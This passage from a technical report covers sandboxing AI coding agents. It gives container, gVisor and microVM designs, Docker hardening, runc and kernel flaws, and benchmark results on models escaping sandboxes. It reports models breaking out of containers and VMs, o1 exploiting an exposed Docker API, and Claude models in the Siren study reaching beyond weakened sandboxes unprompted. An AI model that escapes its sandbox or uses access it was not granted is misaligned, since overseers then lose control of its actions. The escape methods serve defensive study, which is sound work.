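Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it in version 3.0.0. OpenAI agreed that Codex should not behave this way and paid for the report, but classed the problem as informational and declined to issue a CVE number. It reasoned that Codex now blocks such sockets unless the user's settings explicitly allow them. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation already describes the risk. Techzine reported that the Docker problem had been resolved, but by Lisichkin's account only Cursor shipped a fix in response.

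AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a change like Cursor's in another sandbox tool. The tool now gives an agent access to Docker only if the user opts in, and it warns users who do. This protects people who don't need Docker, but a developer whose project runs in containers still has to choose between withholding Docker from the agent and giving it something close to control of the machine.

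### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own provides stronger evidence that these weaknesses are not limited to Pillar's tests. In this contest, the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for working attacks on previously unknown flaws. Rashidi describes the coding-agent category at the 2026 Berlin contest, where the targets were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. An attack had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, such as when a user opened a project or web page that the contestant controlled. Merely persuading the model to produce forbidden text did not count, nor did attacks that needed an unsafe mode.

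Researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about. The whole contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, but that total includes many other kinds of products.

The winning Codex flaw also involved Git. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) says that Codex mishandled special characters in Git command arguments. If a user opened a malicious folder, the attacker's code could run with that user's privileges. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* adds that the computer needed both Git and PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. OpenAI had issued an update by the time the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory in September.

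### What the repairs cost

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, while in 130 the model simply took a wrong action. Public reports are a skewed sample because people notice a deleted folder sooner than a stolen password. Still, defenses aimed only at attackers would miss much of the harm users report.

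Denying access by default can interfere with ordinary work. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or builds, while others allowed the agent to delete project files. Many assistants, like Claude Code, offer to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to turn it off.

Protecting configuration files (check A in the diagram) is more targeted. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user whenever an agent creates or changes something that the host may run automatically. But agents often need to edit these files, for example when a user asks for help setting up a project, so the rule brings back some of the prompts that sandboxes were meant to remove. The vendor also has to know which files are dangerous. A list of protected files is a denylist, which can easily miss something, as Cursor's repeated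 repairs to its Git rules show.

Running the editor's helpers under the agent's restrictions (check C) avoids this problem because it works no matter which file the agent has changed. Cohen and colleagues recommend it "where possible". But many helpers need more access than the agent does. A Git extension may need the user's login keys to publish changes, and a Python extension may need to find versions of Python installed elsewhere on the computer. Restricting these helpers could break the editor, while moving the login keys into the sandbox would expose them to the agent.

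Pillar's own product records which files the agent wrote, which programs outside the sandbox read them, and whether anything then ran. This record could reveal an attack that uses a file nobody had thought to protect, but it would not by itself prevent the attack.

### Changes that can be undone

Zhong and colleagues took another approach with YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent works with what looks like the real disk, while the original files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations.

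Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and considered the changes normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. The user could still have rejected those changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them.

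Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, the same as Codex with its own sandbox. A script answered the prompts, so these tests don't show how carefully a person would review a long list of changes at the end of a session, when approval fatigue could return.

Holding back changes should also interrupt the Python attack on Cursor. As long as the editor runs outside YoloFS, its extension would see only the original files, without the malicious program, until the user accepted the change. But the developer could not see the agent's work in the editor as it happened. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, while Pillar's attacks on Cursor's virtual environments and Docker access were on macOS.

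YoloFS restores files but not running programs. DeltaBox, a sandbox built on a microVM, restores both. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a typical step changes about 12% of an agent's working memory and about 0.005% of its files, so DeltaBox saves only the differences. Saving a checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds, usually while the agent is waiting for the model, and restoring one takes about 2 milliseconds. E2B, a commercial sandbox that they ran on their own machines, took about 1,070 milliseconds to save and about 425 to restore.

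Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and return to the best one, and for training models in large numbers of identical sandboxes. Its speed would also make it practical to save a checkpoint before every code action. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything outside the sandbox, so if a program has already emailed a password to an attacker, the attacker still has it.

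## Docker containers tested against AI models

Cursor and Codex ran on machines with many other programs that trusted the agent's project folder. A developer can separate an agent from most of those programs by running it in a container, for example with Docker. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that large providers typically use gVisor or microVMs, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers. To test whether language models can break out of such containers, the team built the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in March 2026.

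### How a container isolates code

When Docker starts a container, a small program called runc uses the host's kernel to limit what the container's processes can see and do, then launches the code.

Namespaces determine what a process can see. A process with its own file namespace sees only the folders that someone has put in the container. A process with its own process namespace cannot list or interrupt programs outside the container. If the invoice program runs in a container that holds only the invoice folder, it cannot see the neighboring payroll folder.

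Control groups, or cgroups, limit a process's use of resources such as memory, processor time and the number of processes it can start. A runaway loop then reaches the container's limit, and the rest of the machine keeps running. Cgroups can also block access to hardware devices.

Linux divides the powers of the administrator account, root, into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. Docker grants a container 14 of them by default, so code can run as root inside a container and still lack most of root's power over the host. Docker also uses a kernel filter called seccomp, which by default blocks a few dozen system calls that ordinary programs rarely need.

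### Why the shared kernel matters

All these limits depend on the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat them all. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server with their default settings. One of them, Daytona, uses ordinary runc containers, and the kernel version read from inside its container was identical to the host's. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger can therefore be triggered from inside the container too, until someone patches the host.

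Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 operations that past attacks on kernels and containers had relied on. Code in Daytona could reach 11 of them, compared with five in gVisor, so two products that both use containers can offer quite different protection. To exploit an operation, an attacker would also need an unpatched flaw in that part of the kernel. Daytona's default setup had no system-call filter, which is one of the main ways to keep code away from risky parts of the kernel. Its device rules worked better and blocked 21 of the 25 device files in the sample.

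### Settings that hand over the host

Developers often loosen a container's limits to get something working, for instance because an agent has to build other containers or save its results on the host. SandboxEscapeBench includes several settings of this kind, and some of them give away the whole machine:

| Setting | What it gives the code | Hardened alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Every capability, plus the host's hardware devices, including its disks | Ordinary mode with every capability removed |
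| Writable host folder | Control of every file in the folder, which may include files the host later runs | Only the folder the job needs, read-only where possible |
| Docker's control socket | Command of the service that starts containers, including ones with full access to the host | No socket in the container |
| Extra capabilities | Depends on the capability: one allows reading any file on the host, another loading code into its kernel | Only those the job has been shown to need |
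| The host's process namespace | A view of the host's programs and, with one extra capability, their memory | The container's own process namespace |

An exposed socket allows the same bypass seen in Pillar's tests on developers' machines. OpenAI's o1 model used a similar opening during a hacking exercise in 2024. According to Marchand and colleagues, a configuration mistake had left Docker's control interface reachable over the network. The model found the interface by scanning the network, started containers through it and read protected files. Blocking access to the interface from the exercise's network would have prevented this attack.

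A hardened container for the invoice job could start like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --interactive \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --volume "$PWD/invoices:/invoices:ro" \
  invoice-tools python - < total.py
```

The program runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and cannot gain new privileges. It has no network access, can read the invoices but not change them, and can write only to 64 megabytes of temporary space. The space limit would also stop the picture-saving program that filled the disk in Hugging Face's example. Docker's default system-call filter stays on because the command doesn't turn it off. The program prints the total, and the host sends the email in a separate step.

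A hostile instruction in an invoice could still make the program print a false total. Coding agents are harder to confine this way because they need to change the project. If the developer's editor opens the same folder on the host, a malicious file can leave the container through that folder, as happened with Cursor's sandbox. No setting in the command can fix a flaw in the kernel or runc.

### Flaws in runc

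A flaw in runc can let code escape from a container even when the container's settings look reasonable. Rashidi describes one from 2024, CVE-2024-21626, also called Leaky Vessels. Runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's files. Runc version 1.1.12 fixed this.

Three more followed in 2025: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. The maintainers' public advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), disclosed them on 5 November, about three weeks after software vendors received a private warning. Runc is supposed to prevent containers from writing to sensitive files in `/proc`, a folder through which the kernel exposes its settings. Each flaw defeats that protection and can lead to a full escape.

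The attacker needs some influence over how a container starts. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), the attacks use custom mount settings, which attach files or folders to a container. A Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image, can include these settings. An agent that builds images from a stranger's project is therefore more exposed than one that only runs Python in a container its developer configured.

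Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 of runc, and the pre-release *v1.4.0 rc.3*, fix all three flaws. The pre-release notes describe CVE-2025-52881, which affected every known version of runc, as a more sophisticated variant of a 2019 flaw whose original fix was "fairly limited".

Across the five products, the delay in adopting fixes to the underlying isolation software ranged from zero to more than 471 days. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) announced fixes on 4 November, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu had declined to backport them to one runc package in its archive because the change was too intrusive. Daytona's default installation avoided the problem by taking a newer runc from Docker.

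Models are making delays in patching riskier. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber took about an hour to find a kernel flaw that had been public for a few weeks and to write its own attack, which crashed the host.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Each test runs in a container inside a virtual machine, so a model that breaks out of the container still cannot reach the real host. A file in the virtual machine holds a secret string. A run counts as a success only if the model submits exactly that string.

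The model works through a command shell, usually as root inside the container. It has a network connection but no search tool. Marchand and colleagues tell the model that it is an authorised security researcher in a container and that its goal is to escape. They do not tell it which weakness they planted.

Each of the 18 tasks contains at least one publicly documented weakness. Eight tasks involve runc, container tools or settings such as those in the table above, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The tasks have five difficulty levels based on the time an experienced professional would need, which is less than ten minutes at level 1 and one to two hours at level 5. One expert assigned the levels, and two others who rated the tasks independently largely agreed. In the first round, each model had five runs per task and up to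 2.5 million tokens per run.

During development, models also found four routes to the secret that the designers had left open by accident. Two bypassed the container by logging in to the virtual machine over the network with widely known default credentials. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The team disabled password logins, replaced the default keys, and removed the kernel feature and the capability that the other two routes needed. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents the episode as evidence that gaps appear easily, even when security-conscious people design the containers.

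### How often the models escaped

The table shows the share of runs in which each selected model escaped. The first three models had the original budget, and the other four ran in a later round with a larger one.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
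| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% |

In the first round, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, where most of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes. In their discussion, Marchand and colleagues report that both models scored 0.40 on level 3 and zero on levels 4 and 5. Their full results differ slightly and show Opus 4.5 escaping in two of five runs of one level-5 task.

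At level 3, whether the two models escaped depended much more on the particular weakness than on luck. Both escaped in at least four of five runs on the same three tasks, two involving an extra capability and one an old kernel flaw. Neither ever escaped on the other four tasks, which included both of the benchmark's runc flaws.

Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to repeat them. GPT-5.2, for example, escaped in one of five runs from a container with a broad administrative capability. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

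1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

One success in five attempts is weak evidence for that 20%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%. Repeated attempts also help less when a model cannot yet exploit a weakness. A larger token budget for a single attempt may help in that case, since average success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. When the researchers named the weakness in advance, Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on hard tasks, but GPT-5 hardly improved.

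Scores also depend on how willing a model is to continue. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, and it used language typical of a refusal in about 46% of all its runs. Its score probably understates what it could do if it kept trying.

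### Claude Mythos Preview and the larger budget

Within two months of publication, the team tested the four newer models with 40 times the original budget. Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark, meaning it escaped at least once in every task. It escaped in 84% of its 90 runs. In the other 14, the sandbox stopped responding, usually early in the run and after the model had tried a destructive attack.

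Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because a crash would end a real escape attempt and probably alert someone. This is reasonable for measuring successful escapes, but it doesn't show how often Mythos Preview would have escaped if the sandbox had kept running. A crash on a shared host could also harm everyone else using it.

The larger budget does not fully explain the result. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro had as many tokens as Mythos Preview, but none solved a level-4 task, while Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs. It is harder to say how much of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 comes from the budget, because the older models never had 100 million tokens. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited Leaky Vessels, the 2024 runc flaw, while Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Mythos Preview did so in all five of their runs.

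Mythos Preview did better at level 5 than at level 4, so tasks that take people longest are not necessarily the hardest for a model. Every public task has been solved, so the benchmark can no longer measure how far newer models have advanced. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

### Whether agents try to leave

SandboxEscapeBench measures a model's ability to escape a container. The model is prompted to escape, every container has a weakness to find, and nobody is monitoring for attacks. The success rates therefore do not show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work, such as processing invoices.

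*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) measures sandbox escape by Anthropic's models. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The study uses 26 kinds of weakened sandbox, including Docker containers, and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report. The prompts may stress urgency, but they never instruct or permit the model to leave the sandbox.

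Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. They then used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5. A system prompt that described the sandbox and its rules, and told the model to stop and report when it lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%.

Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world rates, because the scenarios are deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Still, an agent can test a boundary without being told to escape, so a careless setting such as an exposed Docker socket is dangerous even when the user is honest and no attacker is involved.

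### Tests of hardened containers

Direct evidence on hardened containers is much weaker. *Claude vs Hardened Container*, an unsigned write-up from Intelligibberish, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet and then Opus 4.5 examined a container with a system-call filter and restricted access to the kernel's files. Neither found a way out, and Opus concluded that escape would require an unpatched flaw in the kernel or the runtime. The test was small, used older models, and relied partly on a model's own opinion that escape was impossible.

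The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, relays a result from tests of nine frontier models in a sandbox that combined Docker's network isolation with system-call filters and Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files. The models found that the filters' rules did not cover every form in which a program can make a system call. A filter that refuses every form it does not recognise would close that kind of gap.

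Mythos Preview has also escaped a sandbox outside the benchmark. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic instructed the model to try to escape, and it developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit that gave it internet access. That sandbox may not have been a Docker container, so the result is weak evidence of how well the hardened settings above would contain a model.

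Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results support this for containers with loose settings or missing patches. For a hardened, up-to-date container, the argument depends more on the fact that it shares the host's kernel, where people regularly find new flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded network access and privileges.

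## gVisor, microVMs and the virtual machine in Claude Cowork

gVisor and virtual machines put more software between an agent's code and the host kernel than a container does. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers in claude.ai, and a virtual machine for the code that Claude Cowork runs on a user's computer.

### One system call in three designs

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places containers, gVisor and Firecracker (Amazon's microVM software) on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host kernel. They differ in how they handle the system call that the invoice program makes to open the seventeenth invoice.

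```text
CONTAINER             gVISOR                MICROVM

program               program               program
   |                     |                     |
   |                  Sentry                guest kernel
   |                     |                     |
system-call filter    stricter filter       Firecracker, inside
   |                     |                  its own sandbox
   |                     |                     |
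host kernel           host kernel           host kernel,

including KVM
```

In a container, the system-call filter lets the call through because almost every program needs to open files. The host kernel then looks up the invoice in the container's own view of the disk and opens it. To escape, an attacker needs one exploitable flaw in any part of the kernel that the filter leaves reachable.

In gVisor, the call goes to the Sentry, a process that does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary program. It has its own networking code. In the version that Young, Zhu and colleagues measured in 2019 for *The True Cost of Containing*, the Sentry passed file-open requests to a second process, the Gofer.

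An attacker has to take over the Sentry first, and even then does not control the host. According to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023), several other layers of defence still confine a compromised sandbox, including a restrictive system-call filter. The attacker would then need a host kernel flaw that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger.

In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, a Linux kernel that serves only that virtual machine. If the invoice is not already in memory, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. The processor pauses the guest and hands control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM passes the request to a program on the host that imitates the disk.

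That program is usually QEMU, which can imitate a wide range of hardware. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) kept KVM but replaced QEMU with a much smaller program. A wrapper called the jailer puts this program in its own sandbox before the virtual machine starts.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To go further, the attacker needs either a flaw in Firecracker's device code and a way out of the jailer, or a flaw in KVM. A flaw in KVM is worse because KVM is part of the host kernel.

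*Dirty Frag*, a sandbox vendor's test from May 2026, tried one kernel flaw against a container and a Firecracker microVM. From the container, the attack read the host's password file, because the container shared the host's kernel and its system-call filter permitted the calls that the attack used. The microVM had an unpatched kernel, no filter and full administrator privileges. The attack worked on the guest's kernel, but every attempt to reach the host failed. Patching the host kernel would fix the container's exposure to this flaw, and a stricter filter could also have stopped the attack. The microVM might have done much worse against a flaw in KVM.

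### Start-up time, memory and speed

Amazon built Firecracker for services that run many customers' programs on the same machines. The 2020 *Firecracker* paper reports that a microVM starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second.

Firecracker adds about 3 megabytes of overhead per virtual machine, compared with 131 for QEMU, according to a 2020 summary of the *Firecracker* paper. On a server with 1,000 virtual machines, that comes to about 3 gigabytes with Firecracker and 131 with QEMU. Firecracker's main weakness at the time was disk access.

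Browserbase's *What is Firecracker*, a more recent account from a company that hosts web browsers for agents, repeats the 2020 figures for start-up and memory and puts the slowdown at 2% to 8% compared with running directly on the hardware. Firecracker starts quickly largely because it leaves out old devices that a general-purpose virtual machine still imitates. This also helps security, because attackers have fewer devices to exploit.

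gVisor does not start a second kernel, but it isn't necessarily quicker to launch. In *A tour of the gVisor front*, a blog post from 2026, gVisor containers took about 500 milliseconds to start, roughly four times as long as ordinary ones. This doesn't show that Firecracker starts faster than gVisor. The two measurements used different machines, six years apart, and counted different steps.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates costs that come with the design from costs that better code could remove. Every system call passes through extra software, the Sentry takes up memory, and its developers chose a programming language for safety at some cost in speed. The networking code belongs in the other group. It uses more processor time than more mature versions, and the developers are still improving it.

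How much slowdown a user notices depends on how often a program makes system calls. gVisor (2021) published an account of its use at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second, and switching between the program and gVisor took up 2% to 3% of the processor activity that Ant sampled. Ant reported a total slowdown of less than 3% for a quarter of its applications and even less for another group. Some applications that Ant had optimised ran faster than in ordinary containers. Services that query a database many times for each request slowed down more. By the same logic, gVisor should barely slow down an agent's calculation, but could noticeably delay the installation of a package with thousands of small files.

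In claude.ai, each session gets its own gVisor container and a temporary file system. This setup is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers' sessions separate. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers spent most of their review on the parts they had built around gVisor, reasoning that attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years.

### A boundary for people who do not read shell commands

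Claude Cowork has to work with files on the user's computer, and most of its users are not programmers. Anthropic gives the example of a command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. A developer can check whether its file pattern matches too much, but an accountant asked to approve it can only guess. Anthropic concluded that when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions, the boundary should always be on and allow none.

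Cowork's first version therefore ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. The engineer who built it also said in an interview with Latent Space that the virtual machine lets Claude do more, because it gives Claude its own computer.

The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. According to Anthropic, the only parts of the host it can access are the workspace folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Claude can still damage anything in the workspace, so a user who selects the whole finance drive for the invoice job puts every file on that drive at risk.

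Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. Read-only access is enough for totalling invoices. The no-delete mode suits jobs such as editing a set of reports, though a program that can write to a file may still be able to overwrite its contents. Company administrators can restrict which folders employees may share.

A link inside a shared folder can point to a file elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic warns that the software must follow such a link to its real destination before checking whether the path is allowed. Otherwise, a link in the invoice folder could lead to the payroll records.

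Cowork's login credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a limited-permission token that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. Code that steals the token gets much less access than it would with the user's own login.

### Moving the agent loop outside

The first version of Cowork also ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine. The agent loop is the software that sends the conversation to the model and carries out each action the model returns. Anthropic considered running it there more secure because, unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no process outside the virtual machine that could run a command unsandboxed.

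But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond to the user and help diagnose such a failure. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that Claude's code can reach.

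Anthropic also moved local Model Context Protocol servers onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, and updates to the machine broke them. Some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other user-installed software, and administrators can choose which to allow. Moving the servers weakens isolation more than moving the loop did. If a server on the host offers a function that can read any file, Claude can call it and bypass the virtual machine.

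### What company security software can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process. The isolation that contains Claude's code also prevents the security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine, so it cannot distinguish code that adds up invoices from code that searches them for passwords. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

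An attacker who is already on the computer could exploit that blind spot. In July 2026, SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reported two weaknesses that the security company Armadin had found in Cowork for Windows. An attacker could use the Windows service that manages the virtual machine to run commands as root inside the machine, and to remove the limits on which websites those commands could contact. Together, the weaknesses would let the attacker send data out from the virtual machine, which security software cannot inspect.

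Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That position is fair if the virtual machine's only purpose is to contain Claude, since Armadin's attack goes from the host into the virtual machine, the reverse of a sandbox escape. The attack matters more to a company that relies on its security software to catch intruders.

NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes a similar weakness on Macs. Several versions of Cowork checked that the virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. Someone who could already run code as the Mac's user could add code to the image that would run every time the virtual machine started. Checking the image's contents before each start would prevent this.

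### How Cowork reached the rest of the Mac

Later in July, the security company Accomplish AI reported a more serious finding, which it called SharedRoot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the company's researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. Claude then read and wrote files all over the Mac without an approval prompt.

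The virtual machine had write access to the Mac's entire file system through a shared mount. Only root inside the guest was supposed to have access to that mount, and Claude's commands ran as an ordinary user. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331 (severity 7.8 out of 10), allowed an ordinary user to become root. As root, Claude could reach any file that the Mac's logged-in user could.

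The guest kernel was therefore the boundary that failed. The attack escaped Cowork's sandbox without needing a flaw in Apple's virtualization software, which had shared the disk as Cowork had configured it to. According to Anthropic's account of the design, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an attacker became root inside the guest. SharedRoot indicates that the limit on folder access was not one of those two.

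Keeping Cowork's login in the keychain didn't protect the user's other secrets. Developers often store SSH keys and cloud credentials as ordinary files in their home directory, and both were accessible.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users who had been running Cowork locally were exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a specific fix. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the local attack route, but people who run it on their own machines still have to protect themselves. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* notes that a patch for the Linux flaw had been available since mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure.

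Patching that flaw would block this attack, but another guest-kernel flaw could still expose the Mac's files. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* quotes Accomplish AI recommending a better fix, sharing only the folders the user has connected or at least making the wider share read-only. If only the connected folders were shared, an attacker who became root in the guest could not open the Mac's other files. Accomplish AI also recommends disabling some Linux features in the guest that make such flaws easier to exploit.

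### Three attempts on a QEMU machine

SharedRoot depended on a permissive file share. In August 2026, Trail of Bits tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, could instead escape a virtual machine by attacking the software that runs it. The target was a QEMU/KVM machine that Trail of Bits researcher Artem Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the model is better at turning known flaws into working attacks than the company's general model of the same generation.

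Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a security contest and could win by breaking out of the virtual machine and reading a file on the host. The agent was allowed to do anything inside the virtual machine. It ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine over a network connection, because Dinaburg expected the virtual machine to crash during the attempts. This made cheating possible, but he could check whether any finished attack really started from inside the virtual machine.

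The host ran Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security updates. Dinaburg had also turned off the kernel's protections against flaws in the processor. Each time the agent succeeded, he updated the software and let the agent try again.

| Software on the host | What the agent used | Outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 as Dinaburg normally ran it | A kernel flaw published a few weeks earlier | The host froze after about an hour | Debian's latest kernel |
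| The same, with the latest kernel | A published flaw in QEMU's networking library, and another that its developers had fixed without calling it a security flaw | Escape | The newest QEMU and networking library, built from source with few features |
| The newly built software | Three unknown flaws, and a kernel flaw whose fix had not reached Debian | Escape | Dinaburg reported the QEMU flaw, which had no patch yet |

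Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes. Only two would count under the stricter standard of SandboxEscapeBench, where a crash is a failure. Dinaburg is confident that the agent would have perfected the first attack with more work, which is plausible given what it did next.

The agent worked for about 12 hours, mostly on its own, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when it froze. Some of the agent's ideas failed. It found a vulnerable print server on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux security feature, blocked the attack. It also tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws, but this was too unreliable to be useful, so turning off the processor protections weakened the host but doesn't explain the escapes.

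According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf*, some of the conditions were artificial. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the model's safeguards, the agent had orders to escape, and nobody intervened for 12 hours while it repeatedly crashed the host. Cornelißen thinks a normal coding model would refuse such a task. But other conditions were ordinary, since many people use Debian 12 and the flaws were real ones on a normally maintained machine. A fix not labelled as a security fix can easily fail to reach users of an older system.

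In the Siren study, Claude models often reached outside a weakened sandbox without being told to, which gives some reason to doubt that agents attack only when instructed. However, those sandboxes had openings that would help with a routine task, and using one takes far less effort and intent than chaining four flaws together.

### The attempt on Firecracker

Trail of Bits also tested the agent against Firecracker. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, in *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, reports that Firecracker was the only environment the agent failed to escape. According to Fame Systems (2026), the agent still crashed the host.

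One failed attempt is weak evidence that Firecracker would withstand a longer one. The crash also shows that code in the guest could trigger a fault on the host. On a server shared by many customers, such a crash would interrupt everyone's work. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) summarises the result as showing some containment, with vulnerabilities remaining.

*"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, by Edera, points out that Firecracker is smaller than QEMU but relies on the same KVM interface. Edera sells a competing product, but the details of the test support its point. According to CyberInsider, the last escape combined one flaw in QEMU, one in its networking library and two in KVM. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker would remove the first two from the host and leave the two in KVM. To complete the chain, the agent would have to find new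 flaws in much less code.

Firecracker has also had flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31052 · Aws · Firecracker* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5747, a flaw from April with a severity of 7.5. Someone with root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747* adds that running code on the host would also require particular conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the flaw.

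### Whether virtual machines are still enough

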